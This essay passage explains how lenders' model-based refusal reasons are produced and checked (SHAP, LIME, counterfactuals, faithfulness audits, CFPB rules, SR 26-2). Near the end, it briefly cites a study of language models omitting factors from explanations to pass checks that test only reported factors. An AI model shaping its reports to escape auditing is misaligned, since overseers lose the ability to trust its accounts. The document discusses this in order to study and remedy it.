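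The best-known method comes from game theory. In *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds among partners who earn more together than apart. Lundberg and Lee applied his method to models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), treating a model's inputs as the partners and its output as the proceeds. Many data scientists now use their software, SHAP.

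To apply the method to the refused woman, start with the average applicant and swap in her values one at a time. Her income lowers the score from 1.95 to 1.55. Her missed payments lower it to 0.80, and her address lowers it to 0.30. Each drop is that input's contribution when the inputs go in that order. Three inputs can go in six orders, and the Shapley value of an input is its average contribution over all of them:

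φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of inputs, i is the input in question, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the score of a mixed applicant who has the refused woman's values for the inputs in S and average values for the rest. The last bracket is therefore the change in score when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases in which one other input comes before it, and 1/3 when i comes last.

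Because the example is a plain sum, the order makes no difference. Missed payments always lower the score by 0.75 points, address by 0.5 and income by 0.4, the same losses as in the comparison with all applicants. Shapley proved that only his division meets a short list of conditions. Three of the conditions are that the shares add up to the total (here a gap of 1.65 points), that partners who contribute equally get equal shares, and that a partner who contributes nothing gets nothing.

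The proof makes the method look more neutral than it is, because someone still has to choose the starting point. If the software starts from the best values, it ranks income as the main reason for refusal, with 2.0 points. The calculation can also be difficult, because the number of sets doubles with each new input and passes a billion at thirty. For large models, the software therefore uses a sample of the sets or shortcuts that exist for certain kinds of model.

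### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed a different approach in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. Their method, local interpretable model-agnostic explanations or LIME, approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single case. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant, some with slightly more income and some with an extra missed payment, and runs each copy through the lender's model. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, by making this quantity as small as possible:

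Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )² + Ω(g)

For each copy z, f(z) is the lender's score and g(z) is the simple model's score. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that closely resemble the applicant, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows as the simple model becomes more complicated.

The example lender's model is already a weighted sum, so LIME would recover its weights of 0.04, −0.5 and 0.1 almost exactly. Each weight is the change in score per unit of an input, but the weights can't be used to rank the reasons because the inputs have different units. If the lender recorded income in tens of thousands of dollars instead of thousands, the weight on income would be 0.4, nearly matching the weight on a missed payment in size, although no decision would change. A common fix is to rescale each input by how much it varies among applicants, but then the applicant's reasons depend on a comparison group after all.

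For a model that isn't a plain sum, the result also depends on how much the copies differ from the original and on which random copies the software makes. Two runs can therefore give different reasons for the same refusal.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different to change the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using these explanations to inform people under European law without disclosing the model.

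The refused woman was 0.7 points short. She would have passed with an income of 47,500 dollars, with no missed payments, or with eight years at her address. One missed payment instead of two would have left her at 0.8, but combined with an income of 35,000 dollars it would have brought her to exactly 1.0.

Many combinations of changes would turn a refusal into an approval, so the software usually searches for the smallest. Comparing them requires a common scale, such as how many dollars of income count as one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues measured each change relative to how much that input typically varies in the data.

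Counterfactuals are useful to someone who wants to apply again. Income was the least of the three reasons when she was compared with the average of all applicants, but it is the only one she can do much about soon. She can't undo a missed payment, and she can gain years at an address only by waiting. However, a lender that selects its reasons by comparison with that average could not just advise her to earn 47,500 dollars, because her missed payments lowered her score the most and the commentary forbids the lender to omit a principal reason.

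### Inputs that interact

Suppose the lender takes off another 0.6 points when an applicant has missed at least two payments and has lived at their address for less than two years. The woman's score drops from 0.3 to −0.3. Neither input causes this penalty alone, so when the software swaps in her values one at a time, the penalty appears with whichever of the two comes later. Each comes later in half of the orders, so the Shapley method assigns 0.3 points of the penalty to each. Missed payments now account for 1.05 points, address for 0.8 and income still for 0.4.

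This accounting is fair, but it doesn't show her that staying at her address for one more year would remove the whole penalty and gain her 0.7 points, as much as seven more years there would have gained her before. She could not work that out from a figure of 0.8, let alone from the words "length of residence". LIME could also miss it if its copies differ from her by only a few months at the address, because none of them would cross the two-year line.

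A counterfactual search works better because it runs the complete model each time. It would show that a clean payment record or eight years at the address would still be enough, but that she would now need an income of 62,500 dollars. It still wouldn't show that two of her problems make each other worse.

### Inputs that move together

Swapping values one at a time can also produce combinations that no real person could have. If a model used age, the software might pair an age of 22 with thirty years at the same address. No such person appears in the model's training data, so the resulting score means very little.

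One remedy is to fill in the missing values from people who resemble the applicant, for example by using the payment record that is typical at her income, but this can give credit to inputs that the model never uses. Suppose the lender's file also records whether someone does casual work, the model ignores this, and every casual worker who applies earns 30,000 dollars. Suppose too that neither fact is related to missed payments or address. Learning either the woman's income or that she does casual work lowers her expected score by 0.4, so the method attributes 0.2 to each. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) criticise this version of the method for that flaw in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. A lender could not put casual work in an adverse action notice, because the reasons must relate only to factors it scored.

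Inputs that nearly duplicate each other can change the main reason for a refusal, even when the score is a plain sum. Suppose the lender gets the same count of missed payments from two credit bureaus and gives each a weight of −0.25, instead of using one count with a weight of −0.5. Every decision stays the same, but compared with the average applicant, the woman now loses 0.375 points on each count. That is less than the 0.5 she loses on her address or the 0.4 on her income, so her main reason for refusal changes from missed payments to address. With hundreds of overlapping inputs, a lender could push an awkward factor out of the top four by accident or on purpose. Grouping related inputs before ranking them avoids this, but someone has to decide which inputs belong together.

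### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) examined adverse action notices and counterfactual explanations together in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Both kinds of explanation pick out a few inputs and leave the rest of the model hidden. Barocas et al. argue that they help people only if several easily overlooked assumptions hold.

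One assumption is that a person can change one input without changing the others. The refused woman might follow the advice by taking a job that pays 47,500 dollars in another city. Moving would reset her years at the address to zero, and her score would be 1.9 − 1.0 + 0 = 0.9. The lender would refuse her again, even though its advice accurately described its model.

Another assumption is that data about applicants show how hard each change would be. A raise of 17,500 dollars may be ordinary for a trainee doctor who is about to qualify and out of reach for a carer who can only work part-time, but the software calculates the same distance for both. The advice also leaves out how a change would affect the rest of an applicant's life. Staying at an address for seven more years could mean turning down better work or remaining in a bad relationship.

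The model must also meet three conditions. It must not change before the applicant returns, since if the pass mark rose to 1.2, her 47,500 dollars would no longer be enough. Increasing a favorable factor must never lower her score, or she could exceed the target and still fail. And the decision must be yes or no, whereas real lenders also set interest rates, so an applicant who barely passes may get an expensive loan.

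Fixing these faults creates new difficulties. A lender that wants to tailor its advice has to learn much more about the applicant's life, so an explanation meant to respect her autonomy becomes intrusive. The lender also gains power, because it chooses which of many true statements she hears. It can limit that power by telling her more, but doing so reveals its model. The three single changes in the example already show that a year at an address counts as much as 2,500 dollars of income.

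### Replies from work on recourse

Computer scientists use "recourse" to mean a person's ability to turn a refusal into an approval by changing things she controls. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) answer part of the criticism by building limits into the search. The lender specifies that age cannot fall, that past missed payments cannot disappear and that years at an address increase only with time. The software then looks for the easiest set of changes within those limits. For the refused woman, it might suggest an income of 45,000 dollars and one more year at her address, which would give her a score of exactly 1.0.

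For the models it covers, the method can also prove that nothing an applicant could do would get her approved. A lender or supervisor could count such applicants before the model goes into use. That may be more useful than writing better refusal letters, because no wording can help these applicants get approved.

*Algorithmic Recourse: from Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2021) covers how one change leads to another. In its example, a bank approves people whose salary plus five times their account balance reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 falls short. In an ordinary counterfactual, he would need to earn 100,000. But if he saves 30% of any extra salary, 85,000 is enough, because his balance rises to 28,000. Ignoring cause and effect can therefore make advice needlessly demanding, just as it made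 the advice to the refused woman too optimistic.

Other researchers look for changes that would still get the applicant approved if the lender later retrained its model. A lender could achieve much the same thing by promising to honour its advice for a year, provided nothing else about the applicant got worse.

These replies deal well with impossible advice and fairly well with changing models. They are weaker on how hard a change would be for a particular person, which can't be determined from a loan file. The causal method also depends on knowing how salary, savings and addresses affect each other in real life. A lender that offered several ways to qualify and let the applicant choose would need to know less about her. It would still decide which options to show, and Regulation B does not require it to show any.

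### Lenders that had not checked their reasons

Even a sensible method for selecting reasons has to be tested on the lender's own model. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reported on examinations of car lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand input variables. Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to make sure their notices complied with the law, including in how they selected reasons when a refusal was based on a model's score. The lenders had also never validated that their selection processes gave accurate results.

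The CFPB held that a lender using post hoc methods must be able to validate their accuracy, though it did not object to the methods themselves. Examiners told the lenders to test the methods they used to identify principal reasons. The lenders rewrote their policies and submitted reports on their testing, which the examiners were still reviewing at the time of publication.

The agency writes about lenders in the plural to protect their identities, so the finding could concern one company or several. It also did not report that any particular applicant had received a false reason. But a lender that has never tested its method has no basis for assuring applicants that the reasons it gives them are true. Testing this is hard, and the next section discusses how it might be done.

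### The rule without its guidance

Lenders had little excuse for being surprised by these findings, because the CFPB had issued two circulars on the subject. Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and that they cannot defend an inadequate notice by saying their technology is too opaque to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that lenders may not pick the closest reason from the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample forms if it is not the real one.

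According to the later circular, for example, a lender whose model rejected an applicant because of her profession probably could not just give "insufficient projected income" as the reason, even if the lender thought the profession a sign of low future earnings. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped would probably have to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop.

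The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars with the date 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents that the agency withdrew at once, according to *CFS Bites of the Month*, a review of the year by the law firm Hudson Cook. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave general reasons for withdrawing the whole batch and raised no specific objection to either circular. It said that it wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that it did not think anyone's reliance on the old guidance justified keeping it. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

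The duty to give specific reasons survived the withdrawal of the circulars because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which both remain in force. So does the commentary's requirement that reasons accurately describe the factors actually scored. The circulars had stated that they imposed no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. The circular that warned against ticking the nearest reason was quoting the regulation's notes on the sample forms. In 2026 the CFPB removed liability for unintended discriminatory effects from Regulation B but kept the duty to give reasons.

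Lenders have lost the worked examples, and applicants can no longer expect a federal agency to hold lenders to them. A lender could now argue that "insufficient projected income" fairly describes a refusal based on someone's profession. The commentary still supports the applicant, since profession is the factor the model scored, but she may have to make the argument herself or find a state official to make it for her.

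Massachusetts provided such an official two months after the withdrawal, in July 2025, when its attorney general settled with Earnest, a student loan company, over several alleged breaches of lending law. The attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that employees who turned down applicants had to pick one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational factors that the company's models scored, such as the rank of the applicant's school, so employees picked another reason when the real one was missing.

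Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, the application allegedly went to an employee, who had to work out why the scoring model had declined it without knowing how that model had reached its decision. The attorney general treated the inaccurate notices as violations of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, and therefore of the state's consumer protection law.

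Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay 2.5 million dollars. It must also document every decision its underwriting models make and keep the records for four years. For each application, it must keep data on the inputs, the model's prediction and how the company used it. Anyone who later doubts a stated reason can at least repeat the calculation with the same inputs.

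## Checking whether a stated reason is the true one

When Earnest's employees picked reasons from a drop-down menu, the notices they sent could be clear and specific but still false, and applicants could not have discovered this by reading them. Finding out whether a reason is true requires comparing it with what the model does. Computer scientists use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which an explanation matches what drove the decision.

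### Testing one explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest treating an explanation as a second, much simpler model. The lender's model f takes the facts about an applicant, x, and produces a decision. The explanation amounts to a rule g that takes the same facts and predicts that decision. It is faithful for this applicant if

g(x′) = f(x′) for x′ = x and for every x′ that differs slightly from x.

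If a stated reason predicts the decision in the applicant's own case, that proves very little, because any reason for a refusal predicts a refusal. A better test is to change the applicant's details slightly and check whether the reason still predicts the decision. The woman from the previous section earned 30,000 dollars, had missed two payments and had lived at her address for a year. The lender's original formula gave her 0.3 points, and she needed 1.0. Suppose the lender tells her that it refused her because it turns down people who earn less than 40,000 dollars.

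| Case | Score | Model's decision | Decision predicted from the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman as she applied | 0.30 | Refuse | Refuse |
| One missed payment | 0.80 | Refuse | Refuse |
| No missed payments | 1.30 | Approve | Refuse |
| Income of 41,000 dollars | 0.74 | Refuse | Approve |
| Three years at her address | 0.50 | Refuse | Refuse |

The stated reason fits her own case but predicts the wrong decision in two of the four altered cases. If she believed it, she might find a job that paid 41,000 dollars, apply again and be refused a second time.

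Someone has to decide how small a "small change" is. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, attach a region to each explanation, containing the cases for which it is supposed to hold. If the region contains only the applicant, every explanation passes and nobody learns anything. If it contains everyone, the simple rule has to do the whole job of the complicated model. Between these extremes, they measure an explanation's error as

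L(x) = P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ lies in the region around x )

This is the share of people in the region for whom the explanation predicts the wrong decision. These people come from the same population as the real applicants, so the test doesn't depend on impossible cases, such as a 22-year-old who has lived at one address for thirty years. Shapley values don't fit this definition because they divide up one person's result among the factors behind it and don't predict anyone else's, so testers have to use other measures for them.

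### What an average hides

A supervisor will want a single figure for how often a lender's explanations are faithful. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a tester can calculate this and also identify the unfaithful ones. The law could then require faithful explanations in a certain proportion of cases, or only in certain contexts, and let the model use more complicated logic in the few cases that need it.

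The obvious figure is the average error, but it can mislead. Suppose that each of one lender's explanations is wrong for 5% of the people in its region. Another lender's explanations are perfect for 95% of applicants and completely wrong for the other 5%. Both lenders have an average error of 5%, although the first gives everyone a decent explanation and the second gives one applicant in twenty a worthless one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore set a maximum acceptable error, γ, and count the cases that reach it:

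L_γ = P( L(x) ≥ γ )

If γ is 10%, the first lender's result is zero and the second lender's is 5%. With 100,000 refusals a year, the second lender would send 5,000 bad explanations.

Even this better figure is weak evidence about any particular dispute. People seldom complain about a refusal that makes sense to them, so the disputed cases are not a random sample, and bad explanations may be much more common among them. Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that if an explanation method is wrong 10% of the time, nobody can trust its explanations or the model behind them. That is true for an applicant who has only the letter, but a checker who can run the model can test the disputed explanation itself.

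### Tests that contradict each other

One way to test whether the factors named in a notice mattered is to replace them with an approved applicant's values and see how much the result improves. Another is to keep the named factors, replace everything else, and see whether the result is still bad. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that tests of these two kinds can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

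In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Suppose the notice may give only one reason. Replacing the applicant's credit use removes 4 points and replacing her late payments removes 3, so the first test favours credit use. Keeping only her credit use leaves no added risk, while keeping only her late payments leaves 3 points, so the second test favours late payments.

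Shanklin and colleagues use the example to examine a method that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing reasons. The method uses Shapley values, so credit history and credit use get 2 points each, and a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. If the credit-use figure in the applicant's file were wrong, correcting it would help her more than correcting either factor in the notice, but she would have no reason to check it.

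Ranking factors by how the result changes when each one is changed alone would solve this problem, but it can miss factors that caused a penalty. If a lender penalizes applicants when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one does not remove the penalty, so the ranking would ignore both. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no single test suits every purpose and that a lender must justify its choice of test by the purpose of the notice. A lender's claim that its explanations are "95% faithful" is therefore hard to interpret unless the lender names the test.

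### Methods that disagree about the same decision

Many data scientists check an explanation by running a second method and comparing the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a refused loan for which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one method and towards approval according to another.

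The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One dataset contained seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants, along with their ratings from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The team trained a neural network to reproduce the ratings. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven facts in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed even more about German loan applicants, whose files contained twenty facts. The team also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know which to choose.

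In newer studies of credit data, explanation methods agree fairly well on which factors matter but less well on their order. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), LIME shared six of its ten most important factors with the SHAP methods on the German loan data. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of ten on a different credit dataset, but LIME's most important factor, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A lender that took its four reasons from the top of such a list could include or drop home ownership by switching between LIME and SHAP.

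Agreement between methods also varies by factor. Three methods in *XALIGN* (2026) gave consistent results for the length and size of a loan. For age, two of them agreed on the direction of the effect, but the third did not fully confirm it. *XALIGN* recommends reporting such a factor as uncertain. That is sensible for an analyst, but a lender can't list a reason as uncertain in an adverse action notice.

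*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations when a model received age as a number and when it received age as a band. In some tests, the SHAP value for age changed greatly in up to 94% of cases, although the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the factors hardly changed, however. American notices list reasons without weights, so such changes would seldom affect them. The study covered only one dataset and one recoded input.

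Applying a second explanation method is a poor substitute for altering the applicant's file and running the model again. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things, as LIME and SHAP do. Agreement does not prove that both are right, since different versions of SHAP tend to agree because they perform much the same calculation, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) showed that developers can train a model so that the methods agree more often.

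### Explanations that survive a ruined model

Another way to test an explanation method is to replace the numbers the model has learned with random ones, which makes its decisions worthless. If the explanations depended on what the model had learned, they should look completely different. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tried this on image explanations, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the model's decision, and found that some of them barely changed.

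One reason, according to Rudin, is that highlighting methods tend to pick out the edges of objects, whatever the model is meant to identify. In her example, the areas highlighted to explain why a picture contains a Siberian husky look essentially the same as those highlighted for a transverse flute. A doctor who saw a tumour outlined on a scan could likewise mistake the outline for evidence that the model had recognised the tumour.

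Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found something similar with a table of medical measurements. They trained a model to classify breast tumours with 96% accuracy, then trained it again with randomly assigned diagnoses. In the case they present, the SHAP charts for the two models are hard to tell apart. This doesn't prove that the charts were unrelated to the models, since each may describe its own model correctly. But no one could have told from a plausible chart whether the model had learned anything about tumours.

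An explanation method that fails the randomisation test is useless for holding anyone to account. Passing is not enough, because an explanation can depend on the model and still give the wrong reason.

### Equally good models with different reasons

So far the model has stayed the same while the explanations varied. But a lender can usually choose among several models that predict about equally well, and the reasons for refusing the same person may differ from model to model. Two conflicting explanations can then both be faithful, because each describes a different model.

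Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often this happens. He trained five models on each of 24 datasets and kept the cases in which all five made the same prediction, about 68% on average. He then made 93,510 pairwise comparisons of the models' SHAP rankings. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rankings had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order. At least one of the top three factors differed in 76.8%.

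Four of the models combined many decision trees. The fifth was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as the example lender does. The average correlation was 0.68 between tree models, but only 0.42 between the tree models and the logistic regression. For defendants whom both kinds of model rated as high-risk, the main factor was previous convictions in a tree model and age in the logistic regression. On data about people's incomes, sex was among the top three factors in the logistic regression but not in the tree model. A fairness check that relied on explanations would have flagged only the logistic regression, even though the two models had made identical predictions.

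Thackshanaramana suggests that organisations calculate how well several models agree on the reasons in each case, and send the case to a human reviewer if agreement is low. This is a good way to find out whether a reason reflects a strong pattern in the data, but it doesn't test faithfulness. An applicant refused by a tree model should hear that model's reasons, even if four other models would have had different ones.

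The existence of alternatives matters more when a lender has to justify its decision. When the lender chose a model, it also chose its reasons for refusing people. It can't credibly claim that it had to use a sensitive factor if another model predicts as well without it. Replacing a model can also make earlier advice invalid. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactual explanations from a tree model trained on the German loan data, and fewer than half still worked on a logistic regression.

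### When the explainer has something to lose

Developers looking for a fault in their own model want to know the real reason for a decision. If three explanation methods give three different answers, they can investigate each one. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context, and they put scientific research and, up to a point, medical diagnosis in the same category. A loan refusal is an adversarial context. The lender knows that the applicant may use its reasons against it, so it gains most from giving reasons that she cannot contest.

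The lender also chooses the model, the explanation method, the settings and often the comparison group, and there are several defensible options for each. For a typical black-box model trained on the German loan data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every applicant. A lender could send the most convenient one without saying anything untrue. Model owners can also manipulate standard explanation methods to produce innocent reasons for decisions that rest on forbidden ones.

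People face similar temptations when they explain their own decisions, but colleagues who work with someone for years stop trusting that person if the explanations keep turning out to be false. A loan applicant may deal with a lender only once, so she has no past explanations to check.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason, so an examiner can check that an explanation is consistent with the model but can't call it the correct one. They are right that several reasons may be equally good, but a lender can still give a false one. If a woman would have been refused a loan at any income, a lender that blames her income has misinformed her.

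They also argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women. This is good advice for a supervisor looking for discrimination, but it helps the applicant less, because the applicant still gets only a letter and needs someone to have checked that it is true.

Anyone checking a stated reason should also test factors that the refusal letter doesn't mention. If a checker tests only the reported factors, the explainer can avoid failing the check by leaving some out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied this incentive in language models and found a remedy that works without adding checks, which is to use a small share of the existing ones on factors chosen without regard to the report. A lender that writes its own refusal letters has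 the same incentive, and a supervisor could use the same remedy.

### Using only models that people can read

Rudin would avoid most of these problems by not using black boxes for important decisions. If a separate explanation matched a black box perfectly, she argues, it could replace the black box. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. It may also predict the model's output from facts the model never used. In American data, age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a rule based on race might imitate a model of reoffending quite well even if race was not one of the model's inputs. A defendant who read that rule as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model had used race.

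Her alternative is a model simple enough for people to follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard. She reports that three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will have at least one.

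Rudin argues that a model can be readable without being less accurate, at least when the data come as a table of meaningful facts such as income and age. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by reading the results, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

Later evidence supports her only in part. In Thackshanaramana's study, which used default settings for all models, the logistic regression was right 79.2% of the time on average and the best tree model 82.7%. *XNNTab* (2025) tested black boxes and readable models on seven datasets, with a maximum score of 1. The best black box beat the better of a logistic regression and a decision tree by less than 0.03 on three datasets and by 0.19 on another. The study's own model, a neural network designed to be interpretable,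 came within 0.02 of the best black box on six datasets and fell 0.064 short on the seventh.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two earlier comparisons. In the first, black boxes were only slightly more accurate than readable models across 16 drug-research tasks. The second looked at public policy and found no direct trade-off. It also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain, which poses a problem for Rudin's argument. Few people could predict what a list of 200 rules will do, even though they can read every rule.

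Finding that one readable model performs worse doesn't settle the question, so a lender would have to try several. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of the data did not reliably show which would do best. Some of the simplest models also take much longer to train.

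The loss of accuracy seems to be often small for tabular data, sometimes large, and hard to predict. It would be fair to ask a lender that wants to use a black box to show how much accuracy it would lose on its own data without one. Even one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong decisions in every 100,000. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, would therefore let financial firms use models that are harder to explain if they perform better and the firms add adequate safeguards.

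Readable models also leave some problems unsolved. The main reason for a refusal still depends on the comparison group, as it did with the example lender's one-line formula. Rudin accepts that it is much harder to say what a readable model would be for images. She also sees a commercial obstacle, since a company that charges for each prediction can't make much money from three rules that anyone can copy. She thinks only a change in policy would overcome this. But a readable model makes it easy to detect a false reason, because anyone with the formula and the applicant's file can do the arithmetic.

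### What a checker needs

For any other model, the checker first has to reproduce the disputed decision, which requires the inputs exactly as the lender had them on the day, including any mistakes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a doctor can usually give reasons for a diagnosis long afterwards, but an AI system can't unless its designers arranged in advance to store the data. The record should also include the explanation and the method, settings and comparison group used to produce it. Without these, nobody can tell whether a different result comes from an error or from another random sample.

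Anyone checking a stated reason also needs the version of the model that made the decision. Some models update themselves as new data arrive, so a lender that tests a reason from March on the model it uses in December may confirm a false reason or reject a true one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that it is unclear how much a model has to change before the rules on model changes apply.

Past decisions and their explanations are not enough to check whether the stated reasons are true. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that when a model has many inputs and each explanation covers only a small region, a checker may need an impossibly large number of cases, because hardly any two applicants fall within the same region. A consumer organisation could not verify the reasons in its members' refusal letters just by collecting the letters. Comparing other people's scores, as the expert in the Austrian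 phone contract case proposed, could work for a scorecard with a few factors, but not for a model with hundreds.

Anyone checking a stated reason needs the right to change an applicant's file and run it through the model as often as necessary. A lender that bought its model may be unable to grant this right, because suppliers often refuse to reveal how their products work. The lender would have to secure access in its contract with the supplier before using the model on anyone.

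Finally, the checker has to be independent enough to choose the altered cases herself and report an unwelcome result. She could work for the lender, as long as she did not help build the model. The supervisory guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed already require this separation when banks validate their models.

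## Explaining a model to a bank supervisor

A refused borrower wants to know why the bank turned her down, but a bank supervisor wants to know whether the bank understands its model well enough to be trusted with it. If a model underestimates how many borrowers will default, the bank lends too much at interest rates that are too low, and it may repeat the mistake on 50,000 loans before the losses appear.

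Supervisors call this danger model risk. The main American text on it is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with two other federal supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, which had guided American banks since 2011.

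In a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk guidelines, including SR 11-7, from five countries. Few of the guidelines mention explainability by name, but much of what they expect from banks is impossible without it.

### From development to audit

Suppose a bank wants to replace its mortgage scorecard with a model that has a thousand inputs. Its developers first state what the model is for. They choose the data and the method, then test the model on loans it was not trained on, including loans from later years. Under SR 26-2, managers who will use the results may question the methods, especially when the results are unexpected. A lending manager might notice that the new model favours people who have recently moved twice. She can't tell whether this reflects a real pattern or a mistake unless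 someone explains why the model does it.

The developers also have to document the model. The guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed require a record of its theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. The logic of a scorecard fits on one page. For the new model, the developers can record how they trained it, but a reader can't learn from that record how the model gets from an application to a score. SR 26-2 is less demanding about documentation. Its short passage on the subject deals mainly with keeping operations running and tracking recommendations, although validators should still document the main design choices.

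Validation normally comes before the bank first uses the model. Validators compare its predictions with what happened, which SR 26-2 calls outcomes analysis, and assess its "conceptual soundness", meaning whether its design makes sense. A model can pass the first test but fail the second. Suppose the bank trained its model on data from years of rising house prices. Borrowers with small deposits rarely defaulted in those years, because anyone in trouble could sell at a profit, so the model learned to treat small deposits as harmless. Its predictions will look accurate until prices fall. To catch the problem before then, a validator needs to see how the model treats deposits as well as its results.

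SR 26-2 accepts that studying the theory behind a model is not always practical. Validators may instead use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. For the mortgage model, they could raise and lower the deposit in a sample of applications and see how little the score changes.

Once the model is in use, staff monitor whether it still performs as expected. If more borrowers default than it predicted, the bank may correct the output by hand, recalibrate the model or rebuild it. The extra defaults show that something is wrong, but the bank needs to know the cause to choose a sensible repair.

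Internal auditors come last and check that the developers and validators did their jobs properly. Under SR 26-2 they generally don't repeat the validation, so they need good records more than an explanation of the model. But many guidelines expect the board and senior managers to understand the bank's models well enough to challenge them.

### Effective challenge

Both SR 26-2 and its predecessor rely on "effective challenge", which is critical review by people who can get a model changed. Reviewers need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to make others act. An analyst who spots the problem with deposits may have the expertise and independence, but her review won't change the model if the head of mortgage sales can ignore it.

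This is accountability in Bovens's sense, inside a single company. The developers have to defend their model to the validators, who can question it, judge it and keep it out of use. The supervisor then checks whether this process works, so it doesn't have to examine every model in detail itself. But if the developers can't explain why their model favours people who have moved twice, the validators have no reasoning to challenge and can only test how well the model predicts.

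The 2026 guidance allows banks some flexibility in arranging validation. The standard for validation is its rigour rather than where the validators sit in the organisation. A bank with an urgent business need may also start using a model before validation is complete, as long as it considers suitable controls, such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring.

### What changed in April 2026

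SR 26-2 ties the amount of scrutiny a model gets to its "materiality", which has two parts. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, measured for example by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help it meet regulations or manage financial risk are generally more material. A simple model that prices 20 billion dollars of mortgages could deserve more scrutiny than an elaborate one that predicts how busy a branch will be. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes.

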